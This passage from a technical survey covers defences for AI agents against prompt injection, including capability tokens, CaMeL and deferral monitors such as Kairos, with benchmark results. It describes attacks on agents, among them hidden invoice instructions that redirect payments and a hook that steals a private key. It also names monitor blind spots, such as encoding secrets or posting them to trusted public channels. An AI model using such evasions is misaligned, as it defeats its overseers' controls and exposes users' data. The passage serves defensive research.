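| A colleague has already paid by hand | Can pay again | Can pay again |
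| The payee record contains the wrong account | Can pay the wrong account | Can pay the wrong account |

As with a signed single-use approval, tying the permission to the invoice's version would catch the colleague's payment but not the wrong account in the payee record.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes close to making the permission part of the action. Every tool call needs a signed token from a policy engine outside the model. The sample banking policy allows one transfer per token, which expires after 30 seconds. However, the token covers transfers in general, and the recipient's account number is passed separately in the tool call, so naming the recipient and permitting the transfer remain partly separate.

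AgentCap makes up for this by checking where the recipient came from. It refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, such as an invoice. A user who asks the agent to "pay the Acme invoice that came this morning" doesn't mention an account number, so the company would have to mark its payee list as a trusted source. Otherwise, AgentCap would refuse the legitimate payment along with the fraudulent one. The sample policy applies this check only to the recipient, so a false amount in the invoice would pass.

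### Narrowing and delegation

An agent often hands part of a task to a helper, which should get only the rights it needs. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) lets programs on FreeBSD, a Unix operating system, limit a helper's rights in this way. Unix programs can already pass each other file descriptors, the handles that Ostia's helper gives out, and cannot forge them. But a descriptor carries broad rights, and even one opened only for reading allows some changes to the file's permissions.

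Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists the permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A program can make a new capability from an old one only if

new rights ⊆ old rights.

A program can also pass on a whole folder. A test runner that receives the project folder can open the files inside it, but it cannot use `..`, which refers to the folder above. Watson and colleagues ruled out `..` altogether because two cooperating programs could escape the folder they were given by rearranging folders during the lookup, which is another TOCTOU flaw.

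Capsicum has a *capability mode*, in which a program can no longer use global names such as file paths or network addresses. Otherwise, a program with a narrowed capability for a file could get around the restriction by opening the same file by name. The program cannot leave this mode, and neither can anything it starts. Converting existing software took little code, about ten lines for the network tool tcpdump and 100 for the Chromium browser.

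File descriptors work on one machine. For online services, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The token carries a list of *caveats*, which are conditions that a request must meet. It also carries a signature computed with HMAC, a digest that depends on a secret key. The service starts with its own key K and computes

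s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

Each new caveat c changes the signature, with the previous signature serving as the key:

sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, cₙ).

The holder receives only the latest signature. That is enough to add a caveat, but removing one would require the previous signature, which nobody can feasibly work out from the latest. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and then check each caveat against the request.

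If Acme's customer had a macaroon for its bank account, it could add the caveats "payee is Acme's account", "amount at most €1,840" and "before 10:30", then give the result to the agent. The agent could add "amount at most €920" before passing it to a helper. A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as an abuse-detection service's approval of the request. To enforce a limit of one payment, the bank has to record that the token has been used, because the holder can copy it.

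Limits on use also need care when an agent delegates to several helpers. AgentCap keeps the action and the resource the same when one agent delegates to another, and requires

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d,

where b is the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, with a prime marking the helper's values. Two helpers that each receive a budget of one call both satisfy b′ ≤ b when the parent's budget is one. Unless they draw on a shared count, Acme could receive the money twice.

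### Where the check takes place

When a program uses a capability, the system has to turn the reference into the object, and it can enforce the limits at that point. This allows for complete mediation, even though Hardy writes that "no authority checking mechanisms are executed" when a capability is used.

In Capsicum, a kernel function called `fget` turns a descriptor's number into the kernel's internal reference to the file. Watson and colleagues put the rights check inside this function. A program cannot reach the file behind a descriptor without this lookup, so it cannot avoid the check. They also made every kernel call to `fget` state which rights it needs, so the compiler could flag any call they had missed. Zhang and colleagues needed a separate analysis to find such omissions in Linux's authorization hooks.

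A capability system therefore mediates completely if programs cannot forge references, every use of a reference goes through the lookup, and programs cannot reach objects any other way. The last condition takes the most work to meet in an existing system. For example, one Unix interface exposes about 3,000 settings and pieces of system information, and Watson and colleagues left only about 30 available in capability mode.

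The lookup enforces the limits of the right, but it doesn't check whether the holder should still have it. Whoever handed over the capability decided that earlier. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions applies here, and it is one reason revocation has been so controversial.

Some of the checking can happen before the program runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its actions as a program in a restricted version of Scala. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use, and rejects the program if a piece uses one it shouldn't.

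In the main example, an agent summarises confidential contracts. The contracts arrive in a sealed container, and the agent can process the text inside only with code that holds no capabilities. Such code can compare two contracts, but it cannot write to a file or contact a server. The result also stays in a sealed container. The compiler also prevents the agent from keeping access to a folder beyond the part of the program that needs it.

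In experiments by Odersky and colleagues, agents wrote such programs with no significant loss in task performance. The trusted computing base includes the compiler, the library of capabilities and the software that runs the program. It excludes the language model, which the researchers assume may be actively malicious.

### CaMeL

Capabilities limit which objects an agent can affect, but hostile text may still influence how the agent uses the rights it has. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses this by fixing the sequence of actions before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

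A *privileged* model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the Acme payment, a simplified program might look like this:

```
invoice = find_email("Acme invoice", "today")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = look_up_payee("Acme")
pay_supplier(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and returns the value in a fixed format, here a number. Hidden instructions in the invoice may make this model return the wrong number, but they cannot add a line to the program or reach the privileged model.

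An attacker who can't change the steps may still change the values in them. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small Python function. The policy receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

In the program above, the account number comes from the payee list. If the privileged model had written a program that took it from the invoice, the number's tag would list the email as a source, and a policy could deny the payment. The amount, however, does come from the invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that forbids a payment if untrusted data have influenced either the recipient or the amount. This rule would block the program unless the amount came from a trusted record such as a purchase order. A weaker rule could accept the invoice's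 amount up to a limit.

A policy protects only the arguments it covers. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a program sends an email to an address that the quarantined model found in untrusted text. The policy requires only that the subject and body be trusted, so the email goes out.

CaMeL confusingly calls its tags "capabilities". *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes CaMeL's definition of them as "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships." A classical capability gives its holder the right to use an object, but a CaMeL tag does not. Even if the program above held Acme's account number with a perfect record of where it came from, the interpreter would still check the policy before letting it pay. The tags are closer to the labels that security engineers use to track how information flows through a system.

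*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL was substantially more secure on the AgentDojo benchmark than three simpler defences: restricting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. CaMeL's loss of utility was comparatively modest, but the loss should depend heavily on the task. If a user writes "do whatever the client's email asks", the privileged model cannot plan the actions, because they depend on text that CaMeL treats as untrusted.

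CaMeL's policies also judge one tool call at a time. They cannot naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as "close every incident ticket that you open". The agent may also do a lot of work before the interpreter refuses the final step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the program before it starts. If a possible path through the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can revise its plan. This check simplifies loops and may reject some safe programs. It can't replace the run-time policies, because some rules depend on values that are unknown until the program runs.

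### The dispute over confinement and revocation

Miller, Yee and Shapiro set out to refute two objections that had kept many researchers away from capability systems. The first was that anyone who holds a capability can give it to anyone else, so the system cannot confine it. The second was that nobody can take a capability back.

The objection about confinement goes back to an argument Boebert published in 1984. Suppose Bob may read secrets but Alice may not. Alice can write to a public file, while Bob can only read it, which is meant to stop him from leaking secrets. If Alice stores her capability to write to the file in the file itself, Bob can read that capability and use it to copy secrets there for Alice to read.

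Miller and colleagues agree that the argument holds for systems that store capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the right to read a file's data doesn't include the right to take capabilities out of it. Bob then gets only data from the public file, and the attack fails. Alice also cannot pass a capability directly to Bob unless she holds a reference to him, and whoever sets up the system can choose not to give her one.

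The objection still applies to agents when a capability is a string of text. A macaroon is a *bearer* token, which works for whoever presents it unless a caveat prevents this. If the harness puts one in the model's prompt, a prompt injection might cause the model to include it in an email. AgentCap reduces this risk by tying each token to one agent and one session. It is safer still to keep the token in the harness and give the model only its position in a list.

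Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can remove a capability from its holder. Their solution for revocation, which Redell described in 1974, is to give the holder access only through an intermediary. Instead of a direct reference to the payment software, the company gives the agent a reference to a *forwarder*, a small program that passes each payment request on, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. Once the company turns it off, the agent still holds its reference but can't use it to make payments. The same is true of any helper that received the reference from the agent.

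The forwarder handles every request, so it restores the up-to-date check that a bare capability lacks. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains why earlier researchers thought they had proved revocation impossible. The earlier analyses covered only which programs held which references, and left out what a program such as a forwarder does with the requests it receives.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested revocation with agents. Its monitor records which capability each delegated capability came from, and revoking one also revokes everything derived from it. In five trials, the user cancelled a task and a helper then tried to send data to a destination the task had allowed. DelegateGuard blocked all five transmissions, while a fixed list of permitted destinations let them through.

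Not everyone found the defence of capabilities convincing. USENIX Security rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003, according to a mailing-list message from Miller. In another mailing-list discussion, Gutmann (2015) objected that one can demolish all sorts of "myths" with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice.

That criticism doesn't affect the logic of the replies, and Miller and colleagues could point to working systems such as KeyKOS, which Hardy helped to build. But Gutmann had a point about practice. Watson and colleagues, who favour capabilities, wrote in 2010 that these had long been confined to research operating systems. They designed Capsicum so that developers could gradually adopt capabilities in ordinary Unix software.

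### Deciding what to grant

Capabilities work well for the Acme payment because the company can describe the permitted effect in one line. But a coding agent usually has a shell, and a capability to run a shell is nearly unlimited. The shell can start any program the user's account can, and each program normally runs with all of the account's rights. A reference to the shell therefore identifies the program the agent will use but specifies almost none of the effects.

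The useful capabilities are the ones the shell's programs receive. A developer could run `pytest` with access to a copy of the project, a folder for temporary files, read-only access to the necessary libraries, and no network. A malicious test could then damage only the copy and the temporary files. However, somebody has to find out what the tests need, which is why Watson and colleagues describe adapting a program to any sandbox as "non-trivial". Coding agents often start other programs, and even that required special support in Capsicum because the ordinary Unix functions for it rely on global names.

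One overly broad grant can undo the protection. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component turns the user's request into the first capability, from which all others derive. When this initial grant was minimal, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external web address to it as a convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the monitor worked exactly as before.

Even a minimal grant can allow a leak if the task requires a channel that outsiders can read. In one test task, the agent had to post comments on a public code review and also had access to details of an undisclosed security flaw. The monitor checked who was posting, for what purpose and where, but not what the comment contained. In 45 attacked runs with a small open model, the monitor reduced leaks from 38 to nine, and all nine were in the code-review task. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no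 monitor that ignores the content and volume of a message can prevent such leaks. A filter that examined the content stopped the leaks in a related test, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

Grants can also be too narrow, sometimes by accident. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed one of their own policies, they found that no agent could ever use the permission to delete a customer record, because two of the policy's rules contradicted each other. Refusals can also have lasting effects in AgentCap, where each one lowers the agent's trust score. By default, the first refusal lowers it from 0.8 to 0.56. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, and the agent would need 79 normal actions to regain that score at the default recovery rate.

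AgentCap's results on AgentDojo give some idea of how much a policy hinders an agent when the policy's author knows the tasks in advance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attack success rate over 949 attacks fell from 33.23% to zero, and the task completion rate without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%, and the completion rate fell by 3.1 points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a source that it didn't mark as untrusted.

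Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote these policies by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and tasks, which they could read before the test. Real users will ask for things no policy author expected. Progent, another system in the comparison, has a model write the policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, Progent's agent completed 68.04% of the tasks, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the arguments the model had anticipated and blocked legitimate calls that used others.

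Open-ended work makes this harder. When a developer asks an agent to find out why a program crashes, neither knows which files, packages or services the answer will involve. The developer could grant a few permissions at first and let the agent request more as it works. Each request would at least name a specific object, which is easier to judge than a shell command. But a difficult bug may need dozens of requests, and the developer would soon be clicking through approval dialogs again.

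## Can the decision wait until the effect is visible?

When a developer cannot say in advance what a bug fix will need, the agent can work in a place where its changes are not yet permanent, and a person or program can judge them before they take effect. This spares the developer dozens of permission requests and provides more evidence for the decision, such as what a test suite did when it ran. But it works only for effects that the system can hold back, and only if the agent can continue working in the meantime.

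### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

If a monitor watches a program step by step and can only stop it, the rules it can enforce are all *safety properties*, as Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). These are rules that some bad thing never happens. Any violation becomes visible at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Write σ for a run of the program and P(σ) for "σ obeys the rule". P is a safety property if, whenever P(σ) is false,

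σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that starts with σ′.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor stops the program at its next attempt to send a message.

A rule that sellers must deliver whatever customers have paid for is not a safety property. After a payment, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can do nothing. The events so far never amount to a violation, because the seller could still deliver.

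Some rules make it hard to decide in time because an action may break the rule if the program ends there but obey it if the right action follows. A monitor that can't predict the program's next action has to block the first one, even though the program may have been about to comply.

### What it can enforce by holding actions back

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors called *edit automata*, which can stop a program, suppress its actions or insert others. In their example, anyone who takes *n* apples from a market must pay for *n* apples. When a customer reaches for three apples, a monitor that can only stop people must either turn away a customer who may be honest or risk a theft. The edit automaton suppresses "take 3" and waits. If "pay 3" comes next, it carries out both actions together. If anything else comes next, it issues a warning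 and cancels the purchase before any apples are taken.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that edit automata can enforce essentially every safety property that a stopping monitor can, as well as some rules that it can't. An edit automaton reports to the program that its actions have succeeded, but carries them out only once the whole sequence obeys the rule. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

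The extra power comes from the delay. In the 2002 paper, the monitor had to pass on each action immediately if the program obeyed the policy, a requirement the later proof dropped. Under that requirement, even edit automata could enforce only safety properties, unless the monitor had advance information about which sequences of actions the program could produce.

### Release, refuse or defer

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) applies this idea to agents. It addresses cases in which legitimate work and the first step of an attack look the same. For example, a coding agent may read a setup guide on the web that says to install a *pre-commit hook*, a script that the program Git runs whenever someone records changes to a project. A hook can steal data the next time it runs, but many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work.

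Kairos runs the agent inside a small virtual machine. The agent can affect the outside world only through the project folder, the network and the terminal where it talks to the user. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent both reach the monitor as file operations and network requests.

For each effect, the monitor can release it, refuse it or defer the decision. What happens during a deferral depends on the kind of effect:

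| Kind of effect | Example | While the decision is open |
|---|---|---|
| Can be staged | Writing or deleting a project file | The agent sees the change, but the real folder stays the same |
| Can be stalled | A request that changes something on a server | Kairos holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Must be decided at once | A request that fetches a web page | The agent waits, because it needs the real answer |

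The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Kairos blocks any effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient of an email or the command to run, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data. It defers all other effects. For example, if the policy lists the company's payee list as a trusted source, a payment to Acme's listed account can go ahead at once, but a payment to an account number that appears only in the invoice has to wait.

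### Confinement and the decision oracle

The design provides three guarantees, which Hempel and colleagues call *confinement*:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These hold even if the agent is malicious and the monitor makes bad decisions. They assume that the agent has no other channel to the outside, that the company providing the language model does not cooperate with the attacker, and that the host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and correct. The threat model excludes *covert channels*, which leak information through side effects such as timing, and attacks that break out of the virtual machine.

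Confinement does not ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. For deferred effects, releasing the right ones depends on the *decision oracle*, which can be a person or, as in the experiments, a separate language model without tools. The oracle can release only what the policy deferred, so it can't override a refusal. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

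The oracle has to read untrusted text to judge an effect, so an attacker may be able to mislead it. In that case, the only firm limits are the operator's outright prohibitions. Without them, the oracle could approve any effect that reaches it.

### A held file write, step by step

The pre-commit hook would pass through Kairos as follows:

1. The agent follows the web guide and writes the hook file. No rule forbids this, but the hook's commands come from an untrusted page, so Kairos defers the decision.
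2. Kairos stores the file in an *overlay*, a layer of changes on top of the project folder, and logs what was there before. Inside the virtual machine, the hook appears to be installed.
3. The agent carries on and records its changes with Git. The hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy forbids this, so Kairos refuses the request.
4. The oracle reviews the held file. It receives the user's task, the origin of the hook's commands and the record of later events, including the attempted theft. It refuses the file.
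5. Kairos discards the overlay, so the hook never reaches the real folder. It then sends the agent a notice that lists what it withheld and instructs it to continue with the rest of the task.

If the hook had only reformatted the code, the oracle could have released it, and Kairos would have merged the overlay into the real folder.

When Kairos defers an effect, it also holds the effects that follow and settles them all together. Removing the hook can therefore also remove the agent's own work, which the agent then has to redo. The prototype can hold only one group at a time. It must settle that group before it defers another effect, before a request changes anything outside, and at the end of the task. A hook that did nothing suspicious until the following week would still look harmless when the group was settled.

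### How it compares with other defences

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and 629 prompt-injection cases. They compared it with several other defences, including CaMeL, which plans its actions before reading untrusted text, and the system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Progent*, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as the agent:

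| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Marking untrusted text | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| A classifier that detects injections | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
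| Kairos without deferral and the oracle | No measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The last row shows that the policy alone stopped about as many attacks as the full system, but it also prevented the agent from completing half the ordinary tasks. With deferral and the oracle, Kairos completed about as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. The policy released 83% of the effects in these tasks without consulting the oracle, and the oracle wrongly refused only one.

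Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by multiplying the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks that failed. For Kairos this gives

0.851 × (1 − 0.027) = 0.828,

compared with 0.692 for Progent and 0.379 for CaMeL. But an agent with no defence scores 0.438, which is higher than CaMeL, although nearly half of the attacks on it succeed. The ranking therefore makes little sense for anyone who would lose far more from a successful attack than from an unfinished task. Such a user might prefer CaMeL, which let through about one attack in 500, while Kairos let through one in 37. On the banking tasks, however, no attack succeeded against either system, and Kairos completed more than twice as many tasks under attack.

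Progent did much better in its developers' own tests. The model that writes its permissions for each task also proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P permits. Progent automatically adopts a new policy P′ only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise requires approval. If an email tells the agent to post a summary to a chat service, for example, permission to post there needs approval. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of the proposed changes asked for new permissions. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the simulated approver accepted every request. When a person reviewed the requests, no attack succeeded.

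That 1.0% and the 11.5% in the later comparison aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and test programs. Still, the difference is a reason to distrust rankings that combine scores from separate papers.

### Open-ended tasks and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable. AgentDyn, another benchmark, has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what it needs to do as it works. Kairos reduced the attack success rate there from 37.8% to 1.7%, and its agent completed 51.7% of the tasks without an attack, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. Progent also reduced the attack success rate to 1.7%, but its agent completed only 6.7% of the tasks. Permissions derived from the initial request are a poor fit for tasks whose steps aren't known at the start. Under attack, however, Kairos's agent completed 37.1% of the tasks, while the undefended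 agent completed 55.5%.

In a third benchmark, AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds in response to the defence. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Kairos, 7.7% against Progent and 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that succeeded against Kairos exploited tasks in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, so the oracle treated the attacker's text as what the user wanted. The simulated attacker's only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded, so an attacker who knew how the oracle worked might do better.

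For both of these benchmarks, Hempel and colleagues ran only Kairos themselves and took the other scores from earlier publications.

The overhead was modest. On AgentDojo, the oracle increased the amount of text the models processed by 17.7% without an attack and 33.6% under attack. The virtual machine boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. If all the roughly 28,000 requests in Joos and Pradel's average coding task were operations on project files, the delay would be almost a minute. But many would involve the virtual machine's own system files, which Kairos doesn't check.

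### What the tests did not cover

AgentDojo and the other benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so there was no virtual machine boundary to test. Hempel and colleagues replaced the boundary with an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. Nobody tried to get around the file system, the network proxy or the virtual machine in these experiments, so the three confinement guarantees rest on an argument from the design.

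The adapter also made the monitor's job easier by supplying each tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument was the destination. In real use, the monitor would have to work from file operations and network requests, so it would probably defer more decisions and rely more on the oracle. On the other hand, the test policies contained no forbidding rules, which would have blocked some attacks outright.

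The experiments do not show how much the waiting itself helped, because Hempel and colleagues switched off deferral and the oracle together. They did not test a version that consults the oracle immediately, before later events provide more evidence. They also note that none of the benchmarks includes an attack built from individually legitimate steps, which is the kind of attack where waiting should help most.

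*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Its system makes an agent's file changes in a shadow copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks them all together before any take effect. In one test, an apparently routine helper command adds a line to a sensitive configuration file. In another, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes a large number of files. The effects of both commands are visible in the shadow copy. If a test suite secretly deleted files, the deletions would be visible there too.

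Cordon caught all 45 harmful workflows in time, while simplified versions of existing defences caught 14. But Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of violation Cordon checks for. The result shows that holding effects back can reveal these problems, but it is weaker evidence of how Cordon would perform against attacks its designers had not considered.

### Effects that cannot wait

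A monitor can simulate an action's success only if nobody outside has to respond to the action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor can't see what the program does with a genuine reply before deciding whether to send the email. Requests that fetch information have the same problem, and they can also do harm because the web address can contain a stolen password. Kairos has to decide on such a request with no more evidence than an ordinary monitor has.

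Some systems let an action happen and try to reverse it later. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) does this for actions such as hotel bookings, which an agent can cancel, perhaps for a fee, although the hotel still sees the booking in the meantime. It holds irreversible actions such as emails until the related work has finished. In 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied on reversing actions afterwards sent 400. When Mohammadi and colleagues misclassified email, Atomix sent 300, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

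A system that holds several irreversible actions for approval still can't guarantee that either all of them or none of them take effect. After approval, the bank might transfer €1,840 to Acme, and the mail server might then reject the payment confirmation. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools can't prevent this. The outside services would need a shared procedure for committing together, and most don't have one.

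Conditions can also change while an effect is held, so a system has to check the effect again before releasing it. Atomix records what data each group of actions has read and cancels the group if another group has since changed that data. With four agents working on the same orders, it allowed no conflicting changes in 100 runs, compared with about five per run without protection. However, Atomix can detect only changes that pass through it.

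### When the agent relies on something that never happened

Suppose Kairos holds the Acme payment and gives the agent a stand-in reply such as "payment accepted". The agent marks the invoice as paid and prepares a message to Acme. If the oracle then refuses the payment, Kairos can discard the change to the invoice record. It is also designed to settle the payment before anything based on the stand-in reply leaves the virtual machine. But the agent has already read that the payment succeeded. Kairos treats the agent as a closed box and can't edit its memory, so it can only send a correction and rely on the model to take it into account. Even a payment that the oracle approves may fail when Kairos finally sends it, for instance if the account lacks funds.

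These false starts lowered utility on the open-ended tasks. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Long tasks also tend to cause more holds. The oracle approves an effect without marking the values involved as trusted, so the next action that uses the same account number or web address has to wait again.

### Tracing where a value came from

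Kairos cannot follow a value through the language model, so it compares what goes into the virtual machine with what comes out. A steering value counts as trusted if it matches a value from a trusted source, ignoring capital letters and spaces. An account number that the agent copies from the payee list without its spaces still matches. If the agent rewrites "1,840" as "1840.00", the match fails, and the amount goes to the oracle if the policy treats it as a steering value. The check takes extra time but does no direct harm.

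A missed match is more dangerous for secrets. Kairos searches whatever the agent sends for pieces of sensitive text, but it won't detect a private key that the agent has encoded. If the attacker supplied the destination, Kairos should still defer the request, because the address is untrusted. But the agent could put the encoded key in a trusted place that outsiders can read, such as the project's public website, and Kairos would release it without consulting the oracle.

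Hempel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an agent under an attacker's influence does not deliberately disguise values. This assumption is strong, since the attacker can instruct the agent to disguise them.

Matching can also make an attacker's choice look trustworthy. Suppose hidden text in the Acme invoice tells the agent to pay a different supplier whose account is on the trusted payee list. The account number matches a trusted value, so the policy can release the payment even though the attacker chose the recipient. To prevent this, the policy would have to tie the account to this invoice.

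A more cautious monitor could treat everything the agent produces as influenced by everything it has read. That would catch the encoded key, but once the agent had read one untrusted web page, the monitor would defer nearly every effect. Cordon instead records which earlier results each later step uses, so if a log contains a password, a summary of that log still counts as derived from the password. This requires a connection to the harness and a description of what each tool reads and changes. Cordon blocks tools that lack such a description, or records their use as a violation.
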